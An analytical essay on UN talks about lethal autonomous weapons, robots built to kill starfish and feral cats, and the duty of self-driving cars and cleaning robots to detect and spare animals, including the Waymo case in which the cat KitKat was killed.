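Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. Since 2023, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has had a mandate to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The group's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system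 as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to a UN transcript, but only after weakening it. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text. They removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike.

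The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead. Reports conflict about France and Germany. WGCU lists both among at least 50 states calling for a strict timetable for binding rules, while RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, lists them among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement.

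Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the UN talks. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. However, Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, also said some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

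States now have until 2028 to develop the instrument. The experts may recommend making it a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The outcome goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument, but the states that opposed binding rules in November can block them again in 2028. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

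The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and those that target people directly, and restricts all others. Unpredictable weapons threaten civilians because nobody can aim them reliably. A ban on targeting people would also protect soldiers who are surrendering, and it would satisfy Asaro, Heyns and Sparrow on the question of intended targets. Under these rules an autonomous system could still shoot down missiles, and perhaps destroy the rocket launcher if nobody was near it. Three days after the conference, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC (2026), told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

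Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one without the states that object. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, according to the ICRC. Countries frustrated by similar delays over landmines wrote the 1997 Ottawa Convention outside the consensus process. The United States never joined it, but over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the convention because they fear a Russian attack, and they might be just as reluctant to give up autonomous weapons that Russia kept.

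## Robots built to kill animals

A military drone that burns down a wood while fighting people kills the birds there as a side effect, but some machines are built to kill animals. Two Australian examples are a family of underwater robots that inject starfish with poison and the Felixer, a solar-powered box that squirts poison at feral cats. The Felixer can't move, but it selects its own targets, so it raises the same questions as the underwater robots.

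### Purpose and side effect

A harvester that crushes a field mouse kills it as a side effect, because the farmer would get the same wheat if the mouse escaped. A Felixer is built to kill cats, so it has failed if a cat escapes unharmed. Coghlan and Parker imagine a case in between, in which an advanced robot on a vegetable farm destroys small animals after working out that they threaten the crop. No person intended the deaths, but the robot kills the animals as a means of protecting the crop. A farmer who discovers this and leaves the software unchanged has adopted killing as a way to protect the crop.

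Intention matters greatly when the victims are people, which is why armies may sometimes launch attacks they foresee will kill civilians but may never aim at civilians. Whether intention matters when the victims are animals is less clear. A frog run over by a mower may lose as much as a rat poisoned on purpose, and a utilitarian will compare only the losses. Tom Regan would object more to deliberate killing, especially when people use the animal as a tool.

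The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989) distinguished between harming someone to gain from their involvement and harming them to remove an obstacle, and thought the first was harder to justify. Killing feral cats mostly belongs to the second kind, since conservationists would be just as happy if the cats had never existed. But one trial also belongs to the first kind, because researchers caught nine cats and released them near Felixers to learn what happened to them after the devices fired.

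Whether a robot is meant to kill also affects what we should expect from better technology. Better sensors help a mower avoid hedgehogs, but they help a Felixer kill more cats while sparing other species.

### Robots that inject starfish

Crown-of-thorns starfish eat coral. When announcing the launch of COTSbot, the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2015) blamed them for about 40% of the Great Barrier Reef's loss of coral cover. That figure reflects research on the years before the mass bleaching that began in 2016, so their share of more recent losses may be quite different. QUT titles its description of the work *Eliminating invasive reef species*, but the starfish are native to the reef and become a problem when their numbers increase sharply.

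COTSbot is a 30-kilogram, torpedo-shaped robot that kills crown-of-thorns starfish. It has stereoscopic cameras, five thrusters and an injection arm. Its designer, Matthew Dunbabin, first tried to identify the starfish by their spiky texture, but some corals are spiky too, and accuracy stayed at about 65%, according to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*. Killing a starfish then meant injecting each of its roughly 20 arms, which was too complicated for a robot. Researchers at James Cook University later found that a single injection worked, and Dunbabin's team trained new recognition software. The robot now injects bile salts, which break down the starfish's tissues and usually kill it within a day or so.

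In early trials on the reef, COTSbot sent pictures through a tether to a boat, where researchers checked each starfish and approved each injection. They later let it work alone while they watched, according to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*. Its successor, RangerBot, navigates using only cameras and also monitors bleaching and water quality.

In QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef*, Dunbabin's team claims that RangerBot identifies the starfish with 99.4% accuracy. That figure alone doesn't determine how often the robot would inject something else. Suppose it examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are starfish, and correctly classifies 99.4% of the starfish and 99.4% of the other objects. It would inject about 99 starfish and 59 other things, so more than a third of its injections would be mistakes. The real rate could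 be much lower, since a robot can look at an object several times before injecting it.

QUT's trials showed that the robots can find and inject starfish, but did not show that they can end an outbreak. The reef's control programme still depends on divers who inject starfish by hand, and there is little public sign that robots have taken over. Dunbabin said he wanted to help scale up existing methods rather than replace them.

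### The Felixer

The Felixer exploits the fact that cats lick themselves clean. It sprays a gel containing the poison 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate) onto a passing cat, which swallows the poison as it grooms. Read, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"*, describe how the older version recognises a target:

1. Four laser range-finders measure whatever passes within four metres.
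2. The animal must break two beams at once, at roughly the height of a cat's body. A higher beam blocks firing at anything too tall, and a lower one blocks firing at animals with short legs or low bellies.
3. The software checks that the animal is moving at about a cat's walking speed and is side-on to the device.
4. If it passes every test, the device fires within a fraction of a second.

Newer units add a camera and an AI model that recognises cats. Both versions photograph the animals they detect, and in photo-only mode they record the animals they would have fired at.

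The four main published trials gave very different results.

| Trial | Cat passes classed as targets | Mistakes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Five sites in South Australia, 2017 | 82% of 66 | 11 of 62 poultry, 21 of 218 tammar wallabies, 8 of 189 kangaroos, 2 of 25 dogs |
| Fenced paddock in South Australia, 2018 | 77% of 43 | None of 1,024 |
| Mostly Tasmania, 2020–21 | 48% | 23% of 528 Tasmanian devils, 12% of 25 wombats, 1 of 507 spotted-tailed quolls |
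| New South Wales desert, 2021–23 | 26% of 1,144 | 10 animals and a tumbleweed in about 16,300 passes |

The Tasmanian results come from *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022). The study used the older sensors in photo-only mode, so no devil was poisoned. Devils are about the size and shape of cats and walk like them, so a Felixer that is very safe in a desert may be dangerous to an endangered species elsewhere.

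The largest trial, reported in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024), used up to nine devices in Sturt National Park over 30 months. The devices fired at nine kangaroos and a bilby, a small burrowing marsupial, but at none of the 273 people who passed. All of these mistakes came from the laser-only models, but the AI model ran for only 601 of the trial's 4,642 trap-nights, so we know less about it.

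A mistaken firing doesn't always kill, since many Australian animals tolerate 1080, which occurs naturally in some native plants. Pedler and colleagues calculate that a 25-kilogram red kangaroo would have to swallow ten cartridges to reach the dose that kills half of such kangaroos. But Rickards and colleagues give a much lower lethal dose for eastern grey kangaroos, 0.29 milligrams per kilogram. At that dose, one 8-milligram cartridge could kill a kangaroo of about 27 kilograms if it licked off all the gel.

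The Felixers seemed to reduce the number of cats. Cameras recorded 19 cat detections per 100 nights in the area with Felixers, compared with 46 in a neighbouring area. Pedler and colleagues caution that they compared only two areas and that cats could move between them. The evidence from the fenced paddock is clearer. In *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020) estimate that 20 devices killed nearly two-thirds of about 50 cats in six weeks. A professional shooter killed the remaining 19.

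John Read, who founded the company that makes Felixers, co-wrote all four studies, and Katherine Moseby, a shareholder, co-wrote three. In the largest trial, neither of them collected the Felixer data or had final editorial control. The unfavourable Tasmanian result was published, which is some evidence that negative findings haven't been withheld because of these interests, but an independent trial would still be valuable.

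Australia's pesticide regulator registered the device in late 2022. The Western Australian Feral Cat Working Group counts more than 180 units across the country. Dempster reports in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* that Victoria has authorised the cartridges on certain public land. Owners can protect a pet with a Bluetooth tag that switches the device off when the pet comes near.

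### The conservation argument

The case for these machines goes roughly as follows:

1. The target species is destroying other species.
2. No gentler method works on the scale required.
3. The machine is more selective than bait or traps.
4. We may kill some animals to prevent the destruction of other species, if we use the gentlest and most selective method that works.
5. Therefore, it is justified to use the machine.

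People who make this argument often leave out the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

There is strong evidence that cats have helped drive native animals in Australia to extinction. The Invasive Species Council, which campaigns for controlling cats, says they contributed substantially to the extinction of 28 native animals, and Rickards and colleagues connect them with most of the country's 30 mammal extinctions since European settlement. It is harder to show that killing a particular cat saves any native animals. The Felixer trials measured what happened to cats, not whether more bilbies survived. The starfish have severely damaged the reef, but killing them does not address the warming water that also harms it.

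We can't say whether a gentler method exists until we know how bad each death is. A starfish has no brain, only a ring of nerves around its mouth and a nerve cord in each arm. It has simple eyes at the tips of its arms, and it moves away from the smell of the giant triton, a snail that eats it. These abilities show that it can detect danger and respond, but not that anything feels bad to it. The New York Declaration doesn't name starfish among the invertebrates that may be conscious. Injecting them seems much easier to justify than poisoning cats, although a day of tissue breakdown would be a terrible death if starfish can feel it.

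Cats can suffer. The poison 1080 stops an animal's cells from producing energy. Read and colleagues call its effects on cats relatively benign, citing earlier observations of 24 poisoned cats that became lethargic without apparent pain. They also filmed two poisoned cats in a pen and saw no outward distress. Both were motionless within six hours and dead within ten. In the desert trial, four collared cats became motionless 1.5 to seven hours after the device fired. However, Miranda Sherley (2007) reviewed the poison's effects on several species in *Is sodium fluoroacetate (1080) a humane poison?* and concluded that it isn't humane. A weak cat may also feel sick or frightened without showing it on camera. The death isn't quick, though on this evidence it may well be milder than critics fear.

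A well-aimed shot kills a cat almost at once. Pedler and colleagues estimate that Felixers cost 274 Australian dollars per cat in one month and 597 in another, while a professional shooter cost 299 and 571. The Felixer figures include cats that the device fired at but did not kill, so the cost per death was higher. The speed and similar cost of shooting undermine the claim that no gentler method is available, at least where a shooter can work. But shooting can fail. When a small cat got into a fenced sanctuary, 15 nights of spotlighting and hundreds of trap-nights failed to catch it. A Felixer killed the cat the seventh time it passed the device.

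Trapping cats, neutering them and letting them go is gentler, but neutered cats still hunt. According to the Australian guidance *Feral cat management tool*, the Felixer can't control cats across large landscapes unless managers also use other methods. Western Australia's conservation department, DBCA, found that in a forest of about 14,000 hectares the devices would have to stay for a long time, because new cats may quickly replace the dead ones. Anyone who defends using them in such places therefore has to justify killing cats indefinitely.

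The machine is clearly more selective than bait. Pedler and colleagues cite a study in Queensland in which cats ate only 3.1% of the baits laid for them, while seven other mammal species and four bird species ate enough to get a lethal dose. At Sturt, birds carried off 57.5% of the baits laid for foxes and wild dogs. It is less clear that the machine is more selective than shooting or cage trapping, since a careful shooter can also tell a cat from a kangaroo, and someone who finds a Tasmanian devil in a cage trap can release it.

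### Rights, compassion and the prey

The most basic objection is to the fourth premise. Regan thought that an animal's rights are no stronger when its species is rare. On his view, a cat that kills a bilby violates nobody's rights, because cats aren't moral agents. People are, so a person who poisons the cat can violate its rights.

The compassionate conservation movement shares much of this concern but doesn't always rely on rights. In *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation*, Arian Wallach and colleagues (2018) ask conservationists to avoid harm, value each wild animal for its own sake whether or not it is native, and look for ways to coexist. Wallach has also argued for protecting dingoes, which may keep cats and foxes in check, though ecologists disagree about how well this works. Australians built the long fence beside the Sturt trial area to keep dingoes out.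 A dingo doesn't necessarily give a cat an easier death than a Felixer's poison does, but people would no longer be doing the killing.

The usual reply is that sparing predators means more of their prey will die. Matt Hayward and colleagues (2019) argue in *Deconstructing compassionate conservation* that refusing to kill introduced animals would lead to more suffering and more extinctions. A feral cat in the Australian bush probably kills several hundred mammals, birds and reptiles a year. If each of these animals matters, killing one cat could prevent a great deal of suffering, even if the cat takes a few hours to die.

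This reply is strong, but we can't count every prey animal as saved. Many small animals die young anyway, and an owl or a drought may kill the mouse that the cat would have caught. Even if hundreds would live longer, someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will want a larger benefit than a utilitarian would. That distinction is less convincing where people created the danger. They brought cats to Australia, and in some places they also put the prey within reach. Managers leave the Sturt area with Felixers, a "wild training zone", open to some cats so that the native mammals they release there will evolve better defences. Regan could object that this uses the mammals as tools too.

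The argument for killing cats is strongest inside a fenced sanctuary. The prey can't leave, a single cat may kill a large part of a small population, and once that cat is dead, no others need to be killed unless another gets in. Few of us would let the cat go on hunting there. The argument is weaker in open country, where other cats move in and nobody has shown that the prey benefit.

### When nobody pulls the trigger

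Those who think that a machine wrongs a soldier by deciding to kill him can't easily extend that argument to cats. It makes no difference to a cat whether its killer recognises it as an individual, and its death is no worse when software, rather than a person, fires the toxic gel. If removing the human makes the killing worse, it must be because of the effects on animals.

Nobody is there when something goes wrong with a Felixer. A shooter who wounds a cat can follow it and shoot again, but the device can't. The collared cats in the desert trial died 230 to 700 metres from the device, and researchers found them because their collars transmitted a location. Pedler and colleagues know of 24 cats that survived firings in one part of the trial, 18 of them because staff hadn't loaded enough cartridges. A loud noise from an empty device may also teach a cat to keep away.

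A Felixer photographs each animal it fires at, which makes the killing more visible in one respect than scattering poisoned meat from an aircraft, where the person dropping the bait may never know what ate it. The photographs are good evidence of targeting mistakes, but they provide almost no evidence of suffering because they don't show how the animal died.

Machines may also lead people to kill more animals by making killing easier. Coghlan and Parker describe a 2015 case in Western Australia, where scientists had tagged a great white shark for research. The state government used the tag's signal to locate the shark near a beach and ordered it killed, although there was no evidence that it had threatened anyone. Similarly, people with a network of devices that can recognise cats could be tempted to add other species later. This risk is a reason to require public approval for each new target,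 but not to use more human shooters instead.

### Human confirmation or a low error rate

A regulator could require a person to approve each killing, or allow the machine to act alone if it rarely makes mistakes. The researchers who tested COTSbot began with human approval and later moved to the second rule. Australian authorities apply a version of that rule to Felixers. Users must run a device in photo-only mode for at least two weeks, and may not load poison if the device misidentifies more than 0.5% of off-target species.

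The error rate depends heavily on what it counts. In the desert trial, the devices fired by mistake on only 0.07% of all passes by anything other than a cat or fox, but that total includes 2,389 vehicles and thousands of mice, which the sensors could hardly confuse with a cat. The devices fired at 2.25% of kangaroos on the less cautious of two settings. On the more cautious one, they fired at 0.41% of kangaroos but only about half as large a share of cats. The devices could easily meet a limit on the average error rate, but the less cautious setting would fail a limit applied to each species separately.

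Two weeks is also a short time to measure a device's error rate. The desert trial recorded 17,425 passes in 4,642 trap-nights, or about 53 per device every two weeks. If a device makes no mistakes in 53 passes, its true error rate could still plausibly be above 5%. We would need about 600 passes without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, and more for any single species if even one animal is misidentified. Rare animals, which conservationists most want to protect, may not appear at all during the test. Regulators could combine photographs from many sites with the same animals, but they would have to start again for a new species or a major software change.

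Requiring a person to approve each shot avoids some of these problems. A person who could tell a Tasmanian devil from a cat would have prevented most of the mistakes in Tasmania. They might also notice harms that aren't included in error rates, such as when a cat is feeding kittens who would starve without her. The work needn't take much time, as the desert devices fired only 304 times in 30 months. But a cat typically walks through the beams in less than a second, which is too fast for anyone to look at a picture and approve the shot. A person could instead approve a particular cat from its photograph and let the device fire on its next visit, though most of the cats at Sturt were grey tabbies that the researchers couldn't tell apart.

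Starfish move slowly enough for a robot to wait for instructions. But radio signals don't travel far through seawater, so the robot would need a tether or frequent trips to the surface, and somebody would have to stay nearby in a boat. If starfish can't suffer, and the robot rarely injects anything else, this would be a lot of work for little benefit.

For Felixers, a sensible rule would set a separate error limit for each vulnerable species and require cage traps or shooters wherever the device can't meet that limit. Killing correctly identified cats would still need to be justified on conservation grounds, because those deaths count as successes in the error rate. Someone should also review every firing soon afterwards. This wouldn't help the first bilby the device mistook for a cat, but someone could then switch the device off before the next one came past.

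## The duty to detect a possible victim

A Felixer that mistakes a bilby for a cat has at least detected an animal, but many machines that hurt animals never detect them. Suppose a carmaker gives harm to a hedgehog half the weight of similar harm to a person, which is far more than most people would propose. If the car's cameras miss the hedgehog, the software calculates no risk to it, and the car drives exactly as it would if the weight were zero.

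This simple point supports a duty to detect:

1. Giving a being moral weight changes what a machine does only if the machine registers that being.
2. The people who build the machine largely determine what it registers, through their choice of sensors, training images and software.
3. People who owe a being consideration must take reasonable steps to make that consideration effective.
4. Therefore, people who build machines that could harm such a being must take reasonable steps to make the machines register it.

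We already accept the third premise when the victims are people. A driver who sets off with frost all over his windscreen can't excuse himself by saying he didn't see the child he hit, because he should have scraped the glass. It is harder to decide which steps to detect a possible victim are reasonable when that victim is a cat or a duck.

### Four ways to miss an animal

Suppose a self-driving car runs over a hedgehog at night. Its sensors may have picked up nothing that distinguished the hedgehog from the road, which is a failure to sense. The software may have mistaken the hedgehog for a clump of leaves, which is a failure to classify. It may have identified the hedgehog but stopped accounting for it once a kerb hid it from view, which is a failure to remember. Or the software may have tracked the hedgehog throughout and followed a rule not to brake for anything so small.

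When a robot kills a hedgehog, the remedy depends on why it failed to avoid the animal. Giving hedgehogs more weight in the software's decisions would help only if the software identified the hedgehog but did not act on it. Otherwise the company needs to improve the sensor, train the software on more pictures of hedgehogs, or extend the software's memory.

A company sets priorities when it chooses training data, not only when it adopts the rule not to brake. If it trains its software on a million pictures of pedestrians and none of hedgehogs, it has prioritized pedestrians, even if nobody there ever discussed hedgehogs.

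### KitKat

KitKat was a tabby cat who lived for six years at Randa's Market, a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco. At about 11:40 p.m. on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi that had stopped to pick up passengers ran over him as it left, and he died soon afterwards. Waymo confirmed the collision three days later. According to Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, the company said that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

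Two people who had just left a nearby bar gave a different account. They said KitKat had sat in front of the car for about seven seconds, then walked under it and headed for the pavement. The right rear tyre went over the back of his body.

Footage from the shop's security camera, which became public in December, supports the witnesses' account. It shows KitKat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds (Mission Local, 2025). A woman crouches beside the tyre and tries to get him out. She backs away a couple of feet, and within seconds the car drives off.

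The woman was Meg Brigman, who had petted KitKat 20 minutes earlier. She said in The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) that she froze, not knowing whether to hit one of the car's cameras or scream. Waymo's spokeswoman, Katherine Barna, said that the company's video showed the same sequence of events, and that Waymo hadn't mentioned Brigman at first because it didn't want to suggest that Brigman was to blame. That may explain why she was missing from the statement, but not the word "darted". KitKat may well have moved quickly at the end, but he had been under a stationary car for most of half a minute.

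Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, told Mission Local (2025) before the video came out that the car had almost certainly detected KitKat while he was in front of it. Once he went underneath, it couldn't detect him, because Waymo's cars have no sensors there. Her main criticism was that the cars lack "object permanence", the understanding, which even very young children have, that something still exists when it is out of view.

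KitKat's death therefore involved a failure to sense the cat and, if Cummings is right, to keep track of it. Experts told Mission Local that dirt would soon make such sensors useless, which explains why the car lacked them. Improving the software's memory might need no new hardware. If the software recorded a cat going under a parked car and no cat coming out, it could keep the car still and ask the passengers to look.

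Driving software commonly keeps track of a pedestrian who passes behind a parked van, so Cummings's further claim that autonomous vehicles "don't have a memory" is too sweeping. Waymo declined to give Mission Local the car's own video, so outsiders can't tell whether the software stopped tracking KitKat at once or kept tracking him for a while before treating him as gone.

Brigman's behavior was also a clue, whether or not the car detected the cat, because people don't usually kneel in front of a taxi and look under it without a reason. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars are good at predicting what a passer-by will do and can follow a police officer's hand signals. But he thought the car probably couldn't tell that Brigman's crouching might mean something was wrong. It treated her as an obstacle and left when she was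 out of its path.

A child could also crawl under a car. In 2023, a robotaxi from another company, Cruise, failed to detect a woman pinned beneath it after a crash. Scott Moura, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the lack of sensors underneath the car contributed. After that crash, Waymo could hardly claim that the problem was unknown. Cummings called an event like KitKat's death "100 percent foreseeable".

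### Whether a human driver would have stopped

Cummings acknowledged that human drivers hit and kill pets "all the time". Mission Local estimated that human-driven cars probably hit more than a million animals a year on American roads, far below the estimate for birds alone that Singer and Tse cite. In San Francisco, human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year, according to The New York Times. At least a dozen pedestrians had died on the city's streets in 2025 when Mission Local published its article in November.

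Her comparison is about this particular situation. A human driver could have seen the cat go under the car, realised he was still there and checked before driving away. Most drivers might not have done so, since a tired driver might have been looking at his phone, and the kerbside tyre is hard to see from the driver's seat. The driver would have been more likely to notice Brigman, who could have knocked on his window. With a Waymo, her only official option was to scan a code on the outside of the car that leads to a web page with contact details, which is little use in 25 seconds.

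Waymo's cars may kill fewer animals per mile than human drivers do and still kill some that an attentive driver would spare. The New York Times mentions a peer-reviewed paper in which Waymo reported far fewer crashes with its robotaxis than with human drivers. To make the same comparison for cats, researchers would have to know how many cats human drivers hit, and many drivers never report hitting one. Even if a company's cars do better than human drivers on average, the company still has a duty to fix a known fault that it could fix cheaply.

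### A duck in Austin and kangaroos in Australia

In spring 2026, a self-driving car that Avride was testing in Austin, Texas, killed a duck that had left her nest beside a park lake. A resident, Lewis Pierce, said that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all". He also said that the person in the driver's seat had their hands off the wheel and that the car had run a stop sign moments before (Landymore, 2026, *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*). Avride said its data showed that the car had stopped completely at all the relevant signs. The company began an investigation and temporarily kept its cars off the roads around the lake.

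We can't tell from Pierce's account which failure killed the duck. A car would drive straight on if its sensors missed her, if its software classified her as a paper bag, or if it had a rule against braking for birds. We would need the car's data to know which happened, and Avride's reported statement addressed the stop signs rather than the duck. If Pierce is right about the person in the driver's seat, having a human there didn't save the duck either.

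Keeping driverless cars away from the lake is a crude precaution that makes passengers' routes slightly longer, but it protects ducks without the cars having to detect them. Cummings supports similar exclusions to protect people, and suggested that counties should be able to keep driverless cars out of areas with many homeless encampments.

A system can detect an animal and still misjudge how far away it is, as Volvo found with kangaroos. The company had developed its large-animal detection in Sweden, where moose and deer matter most to drivers. In 2017, its Australian staff told the broadcaster ABC that the system misjudged the distance to kangaroos because it used the ground as a reference point. A kangaroo in mid-hop appeared farther away than it was, then closer when it landed. Software that works well on the animals its engineers tested may fail on an animal that moves differently.

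### Why Waymo doesn't always brake for small animals

Sometimes a company decides that its cars should keep going after detecting an animal. In *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024), David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, explained the company's approach. For large animals, Waymo gives priority to reducing the potential for human injury, and its cars try to avoid a collision. He said of small animals, such as chipmunks and birds, that "braking or taking evasive action for some classes of foreign objects can be dangerous".

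That is true in heavy traffic, but, as with the dog and the motorcyclist, the danger depends on what is behind the car rather than on the class of animal. Waymo's cars have rear-facing sensors, so the software could check, but Margines's remark doesn't make clear whether it does. Berk also asks about foxes, porcupines and animals that might be pets, and reports no answer from Waymo.

Peter Singer told Berk that the goal should be to minimise harm to all animals, human and nonhuman. He worries that programmers will favour humans and their pets, though he would still prefer that to no concern for animals at all. He doesn't want to leave the decision to the market and thinks experts and regulators should guide it.

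Singer's worry is plausible. Braking for a rat is no more dangerous than braking for a kitten of the same size, so if a car stops only for the kitten, its maker can't explain the difference by the risk to people.

### Musk, Waymo and grey kittens

On 3 October 2026, Elon Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10. He wrote that the main remaining problem at night was pets: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* explains that Tesla relies on cameras, which need contrast to separate an animal from the road. According to OKDIARIO's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026), Musk gave no figures and didn't say whether the 11 p.m. limit depended on solving the problem.

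By 12 October, Musk had called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting an update to help Tesla's robotaxis detect animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*). He claimed Tesla had solved the problem but gave no data or release date (Daily Mail, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’*). He also acknowledged that Waymo might have made some improvements.

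Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and says its lidar gives a three-dimensional view at any time of day. Musk calls lidar "a fool's errand". According to Dagens PS's *Koppla husdjuren*, Waymo also says that the animals its cars hit had appeared suddenly and from difficult angles, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the video of KitKat.

We can't tell from the available numbers whether Waymo's or Tesla's cars are safer for pets. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Waymo reported at least nine crashes involving animals to the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and described six of them as involving domestic animals. Tesla reported one, in a robotaxi with a human supervisor. But Waymo's cars drove about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's robotaxis in October 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).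 If that ratio had held all year and both companies' cars had hit animals at the same rate, we would expect about 1.3 Tesla crashes for Waymo's nine. The ratio was probably higher earlier in the year, though, because Tesla's fleet had grown quickly just before October, and one crash is far too few to calculate a rate from.

Waymo's cars also run all night, while Tesla's Austin service now closes 40 minutes before the time of night when KitKat died. Lidar helps detect a grey kitten on a dark road, but neither lidar nor a better roof camera would have found a cat under the car. The two companies argue mostly about sensing, but KitKat, the best-known victim, probably died because the software didn't keep track of him after he went under the car.

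### Bendel's ladybird and hedgehog machines

An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up beetles and spiders along with the crumbs. Machine ethicist Oliver Bendel designed one called LADYBIRD that would spare ladybirds. In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) describes three ways to recognise them. A colour sensor detects red or yellow, pattern recognition measures the spots, and image recognition checks the whole animal. He recommends combining the three because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

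The robot then follows an annotated decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. Bendel, in *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, asks designers to attach their reasons to the questions, and to separate moral reasons from those about cost or safe operation. A tree for LADYBIRD might look like this:

| Question | If yes | If no | Reason for asking |
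|---|---|---|---|
| Is anything in the path? | Ask whether it is an animal | Keep cleaning | Cost: an empty floor needs no more checks |
| Is it an animal? | Ask about its size | Check for jewellery or money, then clean | Moral: people shouldn't hurt animals needlessly |
| Could the robot suck it in? | Ask about its species | Go around it | Operation: a cat won't fit |
| Does the owner want to spare this species? | Stop until it moves on | Vacuum it up | Moral: ladybirds are harmless and eat pests |

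When the robot reaches a ladybird, the answer to all four questions is yes, so it stops. A slice of pizza may pass the colour and spot tests, but image recognition should show that it isn't an animal, so the robot cleans it up. The question about the owner's wishes comes from Bendel's later work. *Toward animal-friendly robots* (2018), a summary of that work, describes a prototype whose owner can set it to spare ladybirds but vacuum up unwanted species.

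The tree's main advantage is that anyone can read it and object to it. One objection is that the tree spares ladybirds largely because people like them. If a spider can suffer, the owner's dislike doesn't make its suffering matter less. Bendel accepts that vacuuming up spiders contradicts the animal-friendly approach, but he thinks that at home the robot may follow its owner's morality. That fairly describes what people would buy, but it doesn't show that nobody wrongs the spider.

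A yes-or-no tree also hides the problem of uncertainty, which Bendel acknowledges. Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability *p* that a red speck is a ladybird. It should stop if

*p* × badness of killing a ladybird > (1 − *p*) × badness of leaving a crumb.

If killing a ladybird is 99 times as bad as leaving a crumb, the robot should stop whenever the probability *p* that an object is a ladybird is above 0.01. Treating everything that is probably a crumb as a crumb would kill many ladybirds. But if the robot's recognition is so poor that it often gives ordinary crumbs a 2% probability of being ladybirds, it will hardly clean the floor. Better recognition would therefore help both the insects and the owner.

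Bendel has also drawn a decision tree for cars, which makes the car brake for any human within 40 metres, avoid large animals and take special care with rare species. The tree leaves out insects and molluscs because a car that braked for them would hardly move in summer. Bendel admits that the braking distance should be calculated from the car's speed instead of fixed. At 60 miles per hour, a typical car needs about 55 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly.

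*Robots that Spare Animals* describes another of his group's prototypes, a lawnmower called HAPPY HEDGEHOG that uses a thermal camera and stops when it detects a hedgehog. A mower can stop more easily than a car, since it moves slowly and nobody is driving behind it. Bendel also suggests that cars should recognise the road signs for toads, hedgehogs and deer and slow down before any animal appears. Like Avride's detour, this protects animals that the sensors might miss.

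### From ability to duty

Machines like these invite the argument that if engineers can now spare an animal, they must. Ability alone can't create a duty, however. A car company could probably teach its cars to avoid fallen leaves, but it has no reason to. The argument needs a reason that was there before the technology:

1. We already have a moral reason not to kill animals needlessly.
2. We excused drivers who killed small animals mainly because they couldn't safely avoid it.
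3. Some machines could now safely avoid it at a small cost.
4. Where an excuse no longer applies, the original reason does.
5. Therefore, the makers of those machines have a duty to avoid killing the animals.

The second premise is partly wishful thinking, because many drivers have never felt they needed an excuse for hitting a squirrel, and society mostly doesn't ask for one. But anyone who accepts that squirrels count should think this attitude has always been mistaken, so the argument doesn't need the premise. The new technology then weakens the company's defence.

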